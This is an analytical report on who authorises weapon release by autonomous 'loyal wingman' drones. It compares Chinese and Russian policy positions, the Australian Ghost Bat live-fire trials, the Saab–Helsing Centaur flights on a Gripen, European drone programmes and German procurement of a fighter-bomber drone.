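After Chinese and Russian officials met in Beijing in February 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024) reported the "proximity" of their approaches to military AI. Both want the discussion to stay in the CCW, where any member can block a decision. Neither had joined the American-led political declaration on responsible military AI, which 46 countries had endorsed by then. But China, unlike Russia, has repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'*.

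| Question | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What should a new treaty ban? | Weapons with all five features | Nothing |
| Is existing humanitarian law enough? | Uncertain | Yes |
| What must people be able to do during a mission? | Suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | Intervene or deactivate the weapon, unless a higher control system does so |
| Who decides the form of control? | Each state, for acceptable weapons | Each state |
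| Who is responsible for an attack? | No particular person named | The official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use, with states and developers answerable for their own decisions |
| Who must approve a weapons release? | Not specified | Not specified |

Either government could therefore send a wingman to attack any F-16 in a marked area, without anyone checking the particular aircraft before the drone fired, and still act consistently with its published position, provided that the attack complied with humanitarian law. China's position would require that people could stop the drone, and Russia's would require an official who knew what the drone could do.

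### How seriously to take these positions

Kania reads China's proposal as "strategic ambiguity". A ban only on weapons with all five features could be largely symbolic, while seeming to legitimise every other autonomous weapon. It would also let China side with the campaigners and pressure the United States and other democracies, whose voters may care more about the issue. Kania links this to the Chinese military's idea of legal warfare, in which a state uses law more to restrict and discredit an opponent than to restrain itself.

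One argument for the narrow ban China proposes is that a ban in the CCW needs the consent of the states that build these weapons, and they are more likely to give up a weapon no commander would want. The blinding laser protocol shows that a narrow ban is possible. China has also acknowledged doubts about whether existing law is adequate. Russia rejects these doubts, and Australia's claim that the law is adequate leaves little room for them. China's test for acceptable weapons is stricter than British policy in one respect, because it requires that they can be "suspended by human beings at any time", while British policy allows control through preset limits with nobody supervising. As a binding rule, this requirement would considerably constrain China's own wingmen, but so far it appears in a working paper that leaves each state to choose its own measures.

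Løvold describes Russia as blocking legal rules, and warns that the planned instrument, whose legal status is unsettled, is vulnerable to further delaying tactics. The best argument for Russia's position is that no single form of control suits every weapon. Britain's example of a ship under missile attack supports this. Similarly, a drone confined to an empty stretch of sea may be safer than one whose overloaded pilot approves every target the software suggests.

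These are good reasons to let control vary, but they do not justify making each state the only judge of whether its own control is adequate. The Russian paper does not answer Sanders's question about which legal rules a person must apply in real time. It requires only that an official make a sound decision when assigning the mission. If that official misjudged what would fly through the area two hours later, the attack might later be found unlawful under existing law. But an outsider would have trouble establishing what went wrong, because Russia reserves the choice of control to itself and accepts no duty to publish its legal reviews.

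## Ghost Bat trials and live firings: who ordered what

The published policies of Australia, China and Russia do not specify who must approve an attack by a drone, but there is a public record of who approved two Ghost Bat weapon releases. In December 2025 an operator aboard an Australian command aircraft authorised a missile shot that destroyed a target drone. A year later, Boeing announced that a Ghost Bat had released a guided bomb in California with the approval of a Boeing operator on the ground.

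### The plan to leave it unarmed

In July 2024 a government source told *The Australian* that Defence had shelved plans for a "killer drone" and would instead use the Ghost Bat for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. *No weapons for the Ghost Bat as drone program shifts to recon* (Nelson, 2024) reports the source's reasons, which were that Boeing had lost out on an American programme for autonomous combat jets and that a reconnaissance drone would spare Defence from writing "rules of engagement" for weapons. Boeing responded that it was "undeterred" in its commitment to autonomous combat aircraft.

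If the single anonymous official behind this account was right, the difficulty of deciding when an uncrewed aircraft may fire was a reason not to arm the drone. The plan to leave it unarmed did not last, and by mid-2025 Boeing had announced that it intended to fire air-to-air weapons from it that year or the next, according to Trevithick (2025), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test*.

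### Handing over the drone in flight

More than one person normally controls a Ghost Bat during a sortie. The Aviationist's *The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is Now Flying in the U.S* (2026) quotes Glen Ferguson, who directs the programme at Boeing, describing the sequence. A "launch and recovery operator" oversees the take-off, then hands the drone to the crew of an E-7A, an F-35A or an F/A-18F, who give it tasks. After the mission, the crew hands it back to the operator, who oversees the landing until the drone has stopped.

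In the Australian trials, "custodianship" means the responsibility that passes between these people. Boeing has linked the word to both the drone's safety and oversight of an engagement, so a custodian seems to do more than keep the drone safe. But custodianship does not necessarily include the authority to release weapons. An operator could have custody of the drone while a more senior officer, in the same aircraft or on the ground, decided whether it may fire.

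Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force tried the arrangement with several drones in a test that Boeing announced in June 2025. The crewed aircraft was an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar, whose mission crew tracks distant aircraft and directs fighters. One operator aboard took control of two real Ghost Bats and a simulated third. The drones practised flying ahead of a crewed aircraft to protect it. Trevithick reports that Boeing, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the US Air Force's research laboratories developed the software together.

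Kadidal, in *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*, places the trial at the Woomera range. The target was simulated, despite the headline, according to The Aviationist, and the Ghost Bat did not have its first live firing until December. The trial is good evidence that one person can hold custodianship of several drones, but weaker evidence about how well that person can supervise them. This is because an E-7A operator does not also have to fly an aircraft, as a fighter pilot does, and Boeing did not describe how the operator approved the simulated attack.

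Shephard Media's *Ghost Bat drone makes first deployment in latest milestone* (2025) reported the drone's first flight away from Woomera, at an air base in the Northern Territory. Later, in September, Boeing (2025) announced that the drone had demonstrated the first four steps of the "air combat chain", as the air force had tasked it to do. Air forces usually list the steps as find, fix (pin down the location), track, target, engage and assess. Ferguson named "engage and assess" as the next phases.

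### The missile shot of 8 December 2025

The live shot took place over the Woomera range during a trial called Kareela 25-4. The Ghost Bat carried an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, on a pylon under its fuselage. The target was an Australian-made Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone that Boeing called "fighter-class".

According to Boeing's announcement (Boeing, 2025), the Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate locations. Once the drone was airborne, an operator in the E-7A took custodianship of it. The Super Hornet flew in combat formation with the drone and identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft then shared the targeting data. The drone adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the target.

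At the Singapore Airshow two months later, Boeing added that the drone had needed only four major commands and had done everything else autonomously. The first column below lists the commands as reported in *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales*, from the defence news site TWZ. The other two columns are inferences from the commands.

| Command | What the person settled | What the software worked out |
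|---|---|---|
| Take off | That the sortie should begin | How to fly the take-off |
| Set up an orbit on a defensive patrol | That the drone should wait, and presumably where | How to fly and hold the orbit |
| Leave the patrol and intercept the target | Which aircraft to go after, and when to start | The route and the approach |
| Arm the weapon and release it once within firing parameters | That the drone could fire at this target | When the parameters were met, and therefore when and from where to fire |

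Custodianship of the drone passed to the E-7A operator only after take-off, so the first command probably came from a launch operator on the ground and the other three from the E-7A. Boeing did not say who sent each command.

A person decided whether the drone would fire at the Phoenix, and the software chose the moment. It is unclear how much the software's choice mattered, because nobody has published the time between the last command and the shot. If the drone was already in position, it would have fired almost at once, much as if the operator had pressed a trigger. If it still had to fly for a minute, a target moving at 900 kilometres an hour would have covered 15 kilometres before launch. Boeing's December account mentions the change of position before the authorisation, which suggests a short wait. In the account given in Singapore, the drone waited after the order until it met its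 firing parameters. The two accounts are compatible if the drone made most of its approach before the order and a final adjustment after it.

It is also unclear whether the operator could have cancelled the order in that interval. Boeing's phrase "engagement oversight" implies some power to intervene, but Boeing has not said what the drone would have done if it had received a late cancellation.

People also chose the target. The Super Hornet's crew found it and passed it to the E-7A, whose operator then authorised the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* reports that neither Boeing nor the Australian military disclosed whether the Ghost Bat could have identified and tracked the target on its own. According to The Aviationist, the drone probably served mainly as a launch platform and relied on the crewed aircraft for detection,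 control and guidance data.

Under the ICRC's definition, the Ghost Bat was not an autonomous weapon system in this test, because people had chosen the specific aircraft it attacked. A human was also in the loop for the attack, although the software controlled the moment of release.

### Boeing's words and the air force's

In its announcement, Boeing called the event an "autonomous weapon engagement" and praised the drone's "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the Chief of Air Force, emphasised the people involved. In remarks quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he described the E-7A's crew as the custodian, which "provided the command authorities for the MQ-28 to deploy, engage, and fire".

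The Australian Department of Defence's article of 12 December (2025) did not mention authorisation. It described the Ghost Bat as "operating as a loyal wingman" to the E-7A when it destroyed the target, and left out the Super Hornet. The ministers' announcement three days earlier, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), mentioned both crewed aircraft but not the authorisation.

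These accounts do not contradict each other. Boeing's list of mission highlights includes the E-7A's authorisation, and "autonomous" can fairly describe the flying, the approach and the timing of the shot. But a reader of only Boeing's opening line might conclude that no person approved the attack, and Defence's article would not correct that impression. Boeing sells the autonomy software and has a reason to stress it. Chappell's account is the most useful on control because he identifies who gave permission, and he was answerable for the E-7A's crew.

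According to Chappell, the E-7A commanded the Ghost Bat while the drone flew in formation with a Super Hornet. Air forces usually expect the fighters and bombers that fly with such drones to control them, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes. Using the E-7A meant the Super Hornet's crew did not have to supervise a drone while flying, but the arrangement depended on the link to the E-7A.

### The nine stages behind the shot

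The table applies the nine stages of Australia's system of control to the December 2025 shot. A stage counts as documented only if a public account describes what happened in this project. Stages five and seven fit loosely because this was a trial rather than a deployment.

| Stage | What happened in the 2025 shot | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | The government funded the drone and backed the test, and Defence holds that existing law covers such weapons | General position documented; no public rule on this drone's weapons |
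| 2. Design and development | Boeing integrated the missile and wrote mission software for the drone | Documented, except for any attack the software would refuse |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Flight trials in 2025 proved the steps before an engagement | Trials documented; legal review inferred from Defence's general practice |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Ground crew devised new procedures for loading the missile, on an aircraft not yet in service | Loading documented; the E-7A operator's qualifications inferred |
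| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Planners chose the E-7A, the Super Hornet, the AIM-120 and the range | Choices documented; who made them, and why, inferred |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | The drone could fire only within its firing parameters | Their existence documented; their values and who set them unknown |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Crews loaded an inert version of the missile during the trial, probably to rehearse | Loading documented; rehearsal and final certification inferred |
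| 8. Strategic and military controls | The E-7A operator held custodianship and authorised the attack | Documented; approval from higher up, and the orders that applied, inferred |
| 9. After-action evaluation | The missile destroyed the target | Result documented; any review of the decisions inferred |

The best-documented decision is the operator's, at stage eight. Much less is public about the earlier decisions that limited what the software could do with the operator's permission. Outsiders can't check those decisions as easily, which is awkward for Australia's argument that control accumulates over a weapon's life.

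The most important inference is that a legal review took place before the shot, which is a reasonable assumption given Defence's general practice. Australian Super Hornets already carry the AIM-120, so lawyers could have relied on earlier work on the missile. But an earlier review could not have covered the new software between the operator's order and the missile's release.

Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who commanded the air force's detachment, said the team went from idea to execution in nine months. Boeing claimed it developed and tested the hardware and software and fired the missile in under eight months. The short schedule does not prove the work was careless, particularly with a familiar missile over a test range, but a new sensor or a drone that chose its own targets would need much more testing. Defence released its AI policy settings only after the firing.

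### The bomb released in California

In May 2026 Boeing announced the drone's first flights outside Australia, three sorties over the Pacific from the US Navy's base at Point Mugu, California. Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026) presented them as a test of autonomous operations and rapid deployment. In June the Ghost Bat joined Exercise Valiant Shield in the Pacific, where, according to Boeing (2026), it took part alongside American fighters, radar aircraft and tankers.

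On 1 December 2026 Boeing announced the drone's first air-to-ground weapon release, also at Point Mugu, using a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb that glides to its target. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) relays Boeing's account of the test. The drone took off and operated autonomously, then moved to a release position some distance from the target, which reduced its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground control station authorised the engagement, and the drone released the bomb.

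Press accounts agree that a company operator on the ground gave the approval, and the published sequence includes no E-7A or air force custodian. *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that a Super Hornet accompanied the drone as a safety chase aircraft, which watches a test flight for trouble. Although the Royal Australian Air Force and the US Navy both took part in the project, the test gives little indication of which officer would approve a bombing run in service.

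The order of events suggests that the software had less discretion than in 2025. *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the drone flew to a suitable position and the operator "subsequently" authorised the engagement. If so, the drone was already close to releasing the bomb when the operator gave approval. Boeing has not disclosed the type of target or the conditions for release, and it is unclear who designated the target.

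Accounts differ on whether the bomb hit. New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* reports that the drone dropped it "on target". Australian Defence Magazine carried text saying that the Ghost Bat "successfully employed" the weapon "against a designated ground target", which describes aiming and releasing the bomb but does not claim a hit. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*, which summarises a Defense News report, notes that Boeing did not disclose whether the bomb hit the target. New Atlas gives Boeing as its source, so it probably inferred a hit that Boeing had not claimed. Boeing's video shows technicians loading an inert bomb, which could test guidance and accuracy but not the effect of a warhead.

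The date is uncertain too. The Polish site Portal Obronny gives 1 December, the day of the announcement, but D'Urso, Newdick and Rogoway all report that Boeing did not disclose the test date. D'Urso noticed that Boeing counted three flights in California, the same number as in May. The name of an image file in D'Urso's article contains the digits 110426, which would mean 11 April 2026 (Australian order) or 4 November 2026 (American order). The April date would place the release among the flights that Boeing announced in May without mentioning a bomb, but a file name is weak evidence.

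Boeing's language followed the previous year's pattern. Its Australian branch announced an "autonomous air-to-ground weapon engagement" on social media, while Colin Miller of Phantom Works, Boeing's advanced research division, spoke of "keeping humans firmly in control". According to New Atlas, Boeing emphasised that the drone could not release the weapon until its operator authorised it. This clearly describes a human in the loop for this test, but not a permanent property of the aircraft.

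### What a staged shot cannot test

Everyone involved in the December 2025 trial knew that the Phoenix was the target. The Super Hornet's crew had to find and track it, but did not have to work out whether it was an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner with a broken transponder. The trial therefore tested whether the operator's permission reached the drone and had the intended effect, but could not test the operator's judgement.

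The trial had one target and one live Ghost Bat. Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, told reporters the next day that he wanted at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. An operator with three drones and several approaching aircraft would have less time for each decision. The June 2025 trial came closer to that workload, but its engagement was simulated.

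Amy List, who runs Boeing's Australian defence business, called the scenario "representative of a real-world mission", and Chappell called it a full combat replication. Those descriptions fit the exchange of data between three aircraft that had taken off from different places, which was an achievement, but they fit the threat less well. The published accounts do not mention the target firing back, enemy jamming or an attack on the E-7A, whose loss would have removed the person with authority to approve the shot.

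One successful shot also cannot establish how often the system would fail, or whether the drone would stop when ordered to. A more revealing trial of human control would have an operator refuse a target, or withdraw permission after the drone had begun its final approach, to check that it did not fire. Neither Boeing nor Defence has announced such a test, though their engineers may have run one in simulation or with an inert missile.

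### Block 3 and the 2028 target

Australia has contracted for 18 Ghost Bats, according to Newdick and Rogoway. Eight are Block 1 test aircraft, nine are improved Block 2s, and one is the first Block 3. TWZ describes the aircraft that fired the missile in 2025 as a Block 2. But according to Shephard Media's *Boeing's MQ-28A targets key 2028 date as Block II ground tests begin* (2026), ground tests of that version began only two months after the firing, so the aircraft was more probably a Block 1 prototype.

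The year 2028 is mainly Boeing's target. Ferguson told Shephard Media that there would be "RAAF [Royal Australian Air Force] operations flying RAAF missions" that year. TWZ reports that Boeing plans to bring Block 2 into service and begin producing Block 3 in 2028. But when journalists in Singapore asked when the drone would become operational, Ferguson referred them to the Australian defence ministry. The government has bought six "operational" Block 2 aircraft as part of an A$1.4 billion investment, and Conroy said it was "our intention" to bring the drone into service.

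The air force has been more cautious, though it had once suggested that operations could start by the end of 2025. In June 2025 Air Commodore Angus Porter, who oversees its air combat capability, said that Block 2 could become operational "if [the] government wanted to take it in that direction", and Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan said the current design was "probably not what we need longer term". Trevithick quotes both remarks, which came before the missile shot and the new contracts.

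Block 3, which Boeing showed in Berlin in June 2026, could change where the custodian sits. In earlier trials, the controller was in a nearby aircraft or at a ground station. Hills and the curve of the Earth limit the range of a direct radio link, but Block 3 adds links that work beyond the line of sight, including by satellite. Boeing says these will let the custodian work from a crewed aircraft, a ground station or a naval vessel "at unlimited standoff distances". TWZ's *Boeing's New Larger Ghost Bat Can Carry AIM-120 AMRAAMs Internally* (2026) adds that the drone could then operate without a crewed aircraft to control it.

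The satellite link increases the number of people who could hold release authority, but it does not determine who should. An officer at a distant headquarters could have more help from intelligence staff and lawyers than an operator in an E-7A and would be safer from attack, but would be further from the scene and depend on a longer chain of communications. Satellite links give commanders another route if an enemy jams the direct radio, as TWZ points out, but an enemy can jam satellite links too.

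Boeing is also designing Block 3 so that each customer can tailor its weapons, command arrangements and "mission autonomy". Ferguson told reporters in Singapore that buyers "can adapt their own autonomous behaviors". Boeing and the German company Rheinmetall have offered the aircraft to Germany, and Japan has discussed joining the programme. A foreign air force could keep Australia's four commands or write software that needs fewer. Australia could make the same change to its own fleet, since Boeing plans to release the new features to existing aircraft gradually through upgrades.

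## European trials and designs: what the pilot keeps and what the software takes

In the Ghost Bat's missile shot of December 2025, a person approved the attack and the software chose the moment to fire. Six months earlier, Saab and Helsing had tried nearly the reverse over the Baltic Sea. Software flew a crewed fighter into position and signalled when to fire, while the pilot kept control of the trigger. Most other recent evidence from continental Europe is first flights and promises by companies that hope to sell drones to Germany.

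### Centaur at the controls of a Gripen

Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence company that specialises in AI, made three test flights with Helsing's Centaur software between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for them. Centaur is designed for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire long-range missiles at aircraft they can follow only on sensors. Saab (2025) announced that the Gripen E "gave control to Centaur", which manoeuvred by itself and then "cued the pilot to fire". The Gripen E has one seat, so the pilot who received the cue was also the safety pilot, ready to take over.

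On the third flight, the Gripen E used its own sensors to track its opponent, a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The missiles were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

Published accounts disagree about Centaur's role in firing. Saab describes a cue, which leaves the decision with the pilot. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that Centaur "issued fire commands" against the other aircraft, which could mean that the software launches the missile. TWZ, Breaking Defense and Airframer also describe a cue, but they probably relied on Saab's announcement. The difference had no consequences in the test because the missiles were simulated, but it would in an armed drone.

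Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* also reports that the first two tests took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. Saab counts all three as flights of a Gripen E. The accounts would fit together better if the aircraft flew each time but met only simulated opponents at first, which would explain why Saab stressed that the third opponent was "real". They would still differ on who was steering, and on that point Saab is the better source because it built and operated the aircraft.

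The team varied speeds, angles and starting positions on the third flight. SOFX, a military news site, reports that the team also disabled communication links in some scenarios and that Centaur still responded successfully. This is useful evidence that the software can fight without outside data, but the tests did not reproduce a drone losing its link. The pilot was still in the cockpit and could refuse the shot or take back the aircraft, whereas a drone's controller can do neither when the link fails.

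The pilot also had an easier job than a wingman's controller would have. The pilot had one aircraft to watch, the software was flying it, and everyone knew what the target was, as in the Ghost Bat's missile shot. This gives a pilot time to check a cue before acting on it.

According to Army Recognition, Saab and Helsing say that Centaur shows how AI can assist pilots rather than replace them. The companies were considering a further test in which Gripens under Centaur's control would work together against two aircraft flown only by their pilots. The claim that Centaur assists the pilot is credible for a Gripen, but Helsing also intends Centaur to fly a drone with no cockpit. Centaur's cue would then have to go by radio to a controller elsewhere, or become an order that the drone carries out itself.

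### The CA-1 Europa, which has yet to fly

Breaking Defense's *Germany’s Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025) reports that Helsing showed that drone, the CA-1 Europa, in September 2025 as a "full-size design study" weighing three to five tonnes, and aimed to have it in service in 2029. By June 2026 the company was building a strike version and had announced a second version for electronic warfare (Helsing, 2026). Aviation Week's *Helsing Targets Electronic Attack Europa CCA For 2031* reports that flight trials of the strike version should start in 2027.

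Until then, the Gripen flights are the best public guide to how the CA-1 might behave in the air, though they are of little use for judging who would authorise it to release weapons, because the arrangement they tested depended on a pilot on board.

### The Valkyrie's first flight in Europe

Airbus is adapting an American drone, the Kratos Valkyrie, which first flew in 2019. It bought two and began fitting them with its own mission software, MARS, at Manching, near Munich. Airbus (2026) said in March that it wanted to offer the German air force an operational system by 2029.

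On 12 October 2026, Airbus and Kratos announced the first European flight of the aircraft, now called the U740 Valkyrie. Airbus did not disclose the date of the flight and gave the location only as a test site in northern Europe, according to UA.News' *Airbus conducts Europe’s first U740 Valkyrie flight*. Szondy (2026), in *U740-Valkyrie Loyal Wingman rockets into maiden flight*, dates the flight to 12 October, but that is probably only the date of the announcement.

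The Valkyrie drone took off without a runway, using a rocket booster. It then manoeuvred at different heights, reached Mach 0.8 and changed its mission in flight. Only the change of mission is relevant to control. It shows that the drone could take on a new task after launch, but not whether the order came from a ground station or another aircraft. Neither the UA.News report nor AVweb's *Airbus, Kratos Complete Valkyrie Drone Flight in Europe* mentions a command aircraft or a weapon.

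It is also unclear how much of the flying and planning MARS did. Airbus had been preparing the aircraft for a first flight with MARS, but AVweb reports that tests involving the software would come after the flight. Großwald, a European defence news site, had described the planned first flight as a "pipecleaner", meaning a basic check before harder tests. The flight may therefore have tested the launch and the airframe but little of the software that would matter in combat.

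Airbus's plan for commanding the drone from a crewed aircraft centres on the Eurofighter. Centrum.cz's *Německo vybírá bojový doprovod pro stíhačky* reports that Airbus and the Israeli company Rafael are adding communications equipment to the fighter's Litening 5 targeting pod. Airbus would also modify the Eurofighter's electronics so that its crew could direct drones. No Eurofighter crew appears to have commanded a Valkyrie in flight by late 2026, whereas Australia had already flown a Ghost Bat under the command of an E-7A crew.

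### An interceptor that fired a missile

MARS also runs Bird of Prey, an Airbus interceptor drone built to shoot down cheap attack drones, not to accompany fighters. On 30 March 2026 Airbus (2026) announced the drone's first demonstration flight, at a military training area in northern Germany. The interceptor searched for a one-way attack drone by itself, detected it and classified it. "After successful identification", Airbus wrote, the interceptor fired a small air-to-air missile at it.

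The opening of Airbus's announcement describes this sequence without mentioning a person's approval, though someone may well have given it, as in the Ghost Bat test. Even so, the software did more than it did in Australia, where a Super Hornet's crew found and identified the target.

Airbus (2026) lists Bird of Prey, the Valkyrie and a heavier planned wingman, the U760 Ravenstorm, as aircraft for MARS. A shared core could let engineers move functions from one aircraft to another. Each aircraft would still need its own limits, even if the code were the same, because automatic classification may be acceptable against a swarm of small attack drones over an empty training area but not for a wingman near civil air traffic.

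### What the companies promise

Airbus says a pilot will "task" its drones rather than fly them. In an example it gave in May 2026, a pilot orders a drone to "scan a sector", and the drone works out the flight path, manages its sensors and sends back the important data (Airbus, 2026). It can do this even where jamming has cut off satellite navigation. Airbus says the drone always operates within "the level of autonomy granted" to it for working without human intervention, but does not specify who grants that level or whether it can include attacks.

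According to Airbus (2026), the software handles "non-critical operations" while an operator watches and can intervene. The software proposes every critical decision, but "the operator must provide the final authorisation". Airbus calls this "meaningful human control", a phrase borrowed from campaigners.

If firing a missile counts as a critical decision, as it surely should, Airbus is promising a human in the loop for each attack. But the article does not define the term, and it concerns Airbus's drones generally, including those that soldiers use at the front. It also leaves the final decision to an "operator", who need not be the pilot of the command aircraft. In its May explanation, Airbus said the person giving orders could be in an aircraft such as the Eurofighter or at a command and control station.

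Airbus's March release advertised the Valkyrie as "fully autonomous or commanded by a Eurofighter". Given the later article, "fully autonomous" probably means that the drone flies the mission itself while a person makes the critical decisions. A customer could reasonably ask Airbus to confirm this in writing. The promise to leave those decisions to a person also does not cover what happens to an attack already under way when the link drops.

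Dassault's promise of a "man-in-the-loop" for the Rafale's drone is less specific than Airbus's, since it may cover only the flying. The French government has said more about the drone's schedule and partners than about its control. Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* lists cooperation with an uncrewed combat aircraft as part of the Rafale F5 upgrade, along with new sensors and a nuclear missile. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, told members of parliament in October 2026 that France would need the F5 in 2035. Any public French rule on who approves the drone's attacks would have to come from the ministry, since Dassault can promise only what its software allows.

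Boeing and its German partner Rheinmetall base their offer mainly on the MQ-28's test record. By the end of March 2026, the programme had completed the missile shot and, according to Centrum.cz, more than 150 flights. The two companies offered Germany an MQ-28 that could strike ground targets by 2029, with Rheinmetall connecting it to German command and weapon systems. Buyers of Block 3 can adapt the drone's behaviour, so a German MQ-28 may behave differently from those in the Australian trials.

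### What Germany has asked for

Germany has published much less about control than the companies that want to supply its drone, the *Jagdbomberdrohne* (fighter-bomber drone). Fakti.bg's *Germany changes course for its new unmanned fighter* lists the drone's intended tasks as strike missions, wider radar coverage and carrying extra weapons alongside Eurofighters and F-35s. The original target date was 2029.

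In October 2026 Germany's defence ministry told Boeing that it would not buy the MQ-28 directly. The ministry refused to discuss possible purchases, citing procurement rules and the need for parliament to review them first, according to UA.News' *Germany abandons direct MQ-28 Ghost Bat purchase*, which draws on a Breaking Defense report. Tests of competing aircraft should begin in 2027, and Germany may not have a usable wingman until the early 2030s. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the wider competition to run into the next decade. The MQ-28 can still compete, and its rivals include the Valkyrie, the CA-1 Europa and General Atomics' Gambit family. The press also mentions Anduril and Lockheed Martin.

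No public German requirement appears to specify who must approve an attack, how many drones a pilot may command or what a drone must do without a link. Germany's general policy on autonomous weapons would probably allow either a drone that waits for approval or one that attacks on its own within preset limits. Airbus's promise that an operator will give final authorisation therefore goes further than the published policy requires. Germany could make operator authorisation a contract requirement, or ask for a mode that does not need it.

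According to *Niemcy rezygnują z dronów bojowych Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, a Polish report from Portal Obronny, the German air force wants full control of the source code and AI algorithms behind the drone's autonomy. This is the most specific claim about a German requirement, but the report names no German source for it and says the formal reasons for dropping the purchase were not fully public. It also presents the Franco-German-Spanish combat air project as a route to Germany's drones, without mentioning that plans for its fighter had collapsed months earlier. The claim is plausible, but it is not good evidence of what Berlin has demanded.

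### Who may change a bought drone's behaviour

Suppose Germany buys a wingman and later decides that a controller's approval must lapse if the link fails before the drone fires. That would require a change to the behaviour software, which determines how the drone carries out an order. Whether the German air force could make the change itself would depend on how the software works and what the contract allows. The contracts for these aircraft are not public, so the table describes the general case.

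| Kind of change | Example | What the air force would need |
|---|---|---|
| A new order | Patrol a different area | A trained controller |
| A new setting | Shrink the largest area in which the drone may attack | Access to the setting |
| A new rule in the code | Cancel an approval when the link fails | The source code, the tools to rebuild and test it, and the right to install it |
| A change in learned behaviour | Break off a chase sooner | The training system and its data, or the supplier's help |

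An air force that can change only orders and settings has to accept the manufacturer's underlying rules. Access to the source code gives it more control, but less so if the software learned its tactics. SOFX quotes an estimate that the version of Centaur on the third Gripen flight had flown for the equivalent of around 50 years, presumably in simulation. Such training adjusts a very large set of numbers, so there may be no line of code that sets when to break off a chase. Engineers can still add ordinary rules around learned software, such as a block on any weapon release outside a marked area. For a firm limit, this is usually easier than retraining and easier to test.

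Companies market control of the software as "sovereignty". Airbus says MARS will give German and other European operators control over software, mission applications, data and equipment. For the CA-1, Helsing (2026) and the German electronics company Hensoldt promise a "sovereign European technology architecture". Boeing offers adaptable behaviour on an aircraft that its Australian branch developed.

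These offers address different dependencies. American export rules can restrict what a foreign buyer does with American technology, and Portal Obronny names them as a drawback of buying abroad. MARS puts a European company in charge of the mission software, but the Valkyrie is still Kratos's design. If Kratos's flight software has its own response to a lost link, Airbus may need Kratos's help, and possibly an American licence, to change it. Helsing's drone would reduce this dependence on American suppliers and rules further. But Helsing, though German, could also withhold its code and training system, and the air force would then depend on Helsing instead of Boeing.

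The right to inspect the software matters as much for human control as the right to change it. Lawyers who review a new weapon need to know what it will do after an approval, which is harder to establish when the supplier treats its algorithms as a trade secret. A government without access to the software has to rely on the manufacturer's tests or try to work out the drone's limits from how it behaves.

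Full access also makes the limits easier to loosen, because a government that owns the software could remove the approval step without asking anyone abroad, and perhaps without telling anyone at home. Faster updates would also make legal review harder. Saab wants to be able to change a fighter's software in "days and weeks rather than months and years", according to Janes, the defence publisher. If wingmen are updated as quickly, legal reviews of every change that affects weapons would have to keep pace, or the armed forces would have to decide quickly and reliably which changes need one.

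### After the collapse of the joint fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to include a "combat cloud", a network to connect the new fighter and its drones. In 2019 Dassault took the lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud. The two companies then fought over leadership and intellectual property, and the governments wanted different aircraft. France needs one that can carry nuclear weapons and fly from a carrier. In June 2026 Germany left the joint fighter project, and in July President Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and engine had ended but would continue on other parts, including the cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*.

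France now plans its own successor to the Rafale, to fly conventional missions in 2040, and would accept partners only if the project does not depend on them. Germany has not chosen, and its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wants a decision by the end of March 2027. He described two options in November, as reported in Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027*. Germany could join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, reports that a ministry paper is said to favour Sweden and Spain.

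The split has changed little about who writes the rules on autonomy. France and Germany each already had their own policy, and their joint papers on autonomous weapons did not depend on a shared aircraft. Germany's choice of partner would not obviously constrain its policy either, since Britain and Sweden also accept attacks within limits that people set beforehand. But the split has made it less likely that the two countries will share a family of drones with the same limits built into its software. Dassault is designing the Rafale's drone for France, while several companies compete to supply Germany's, and each government will have to write its own requirements.

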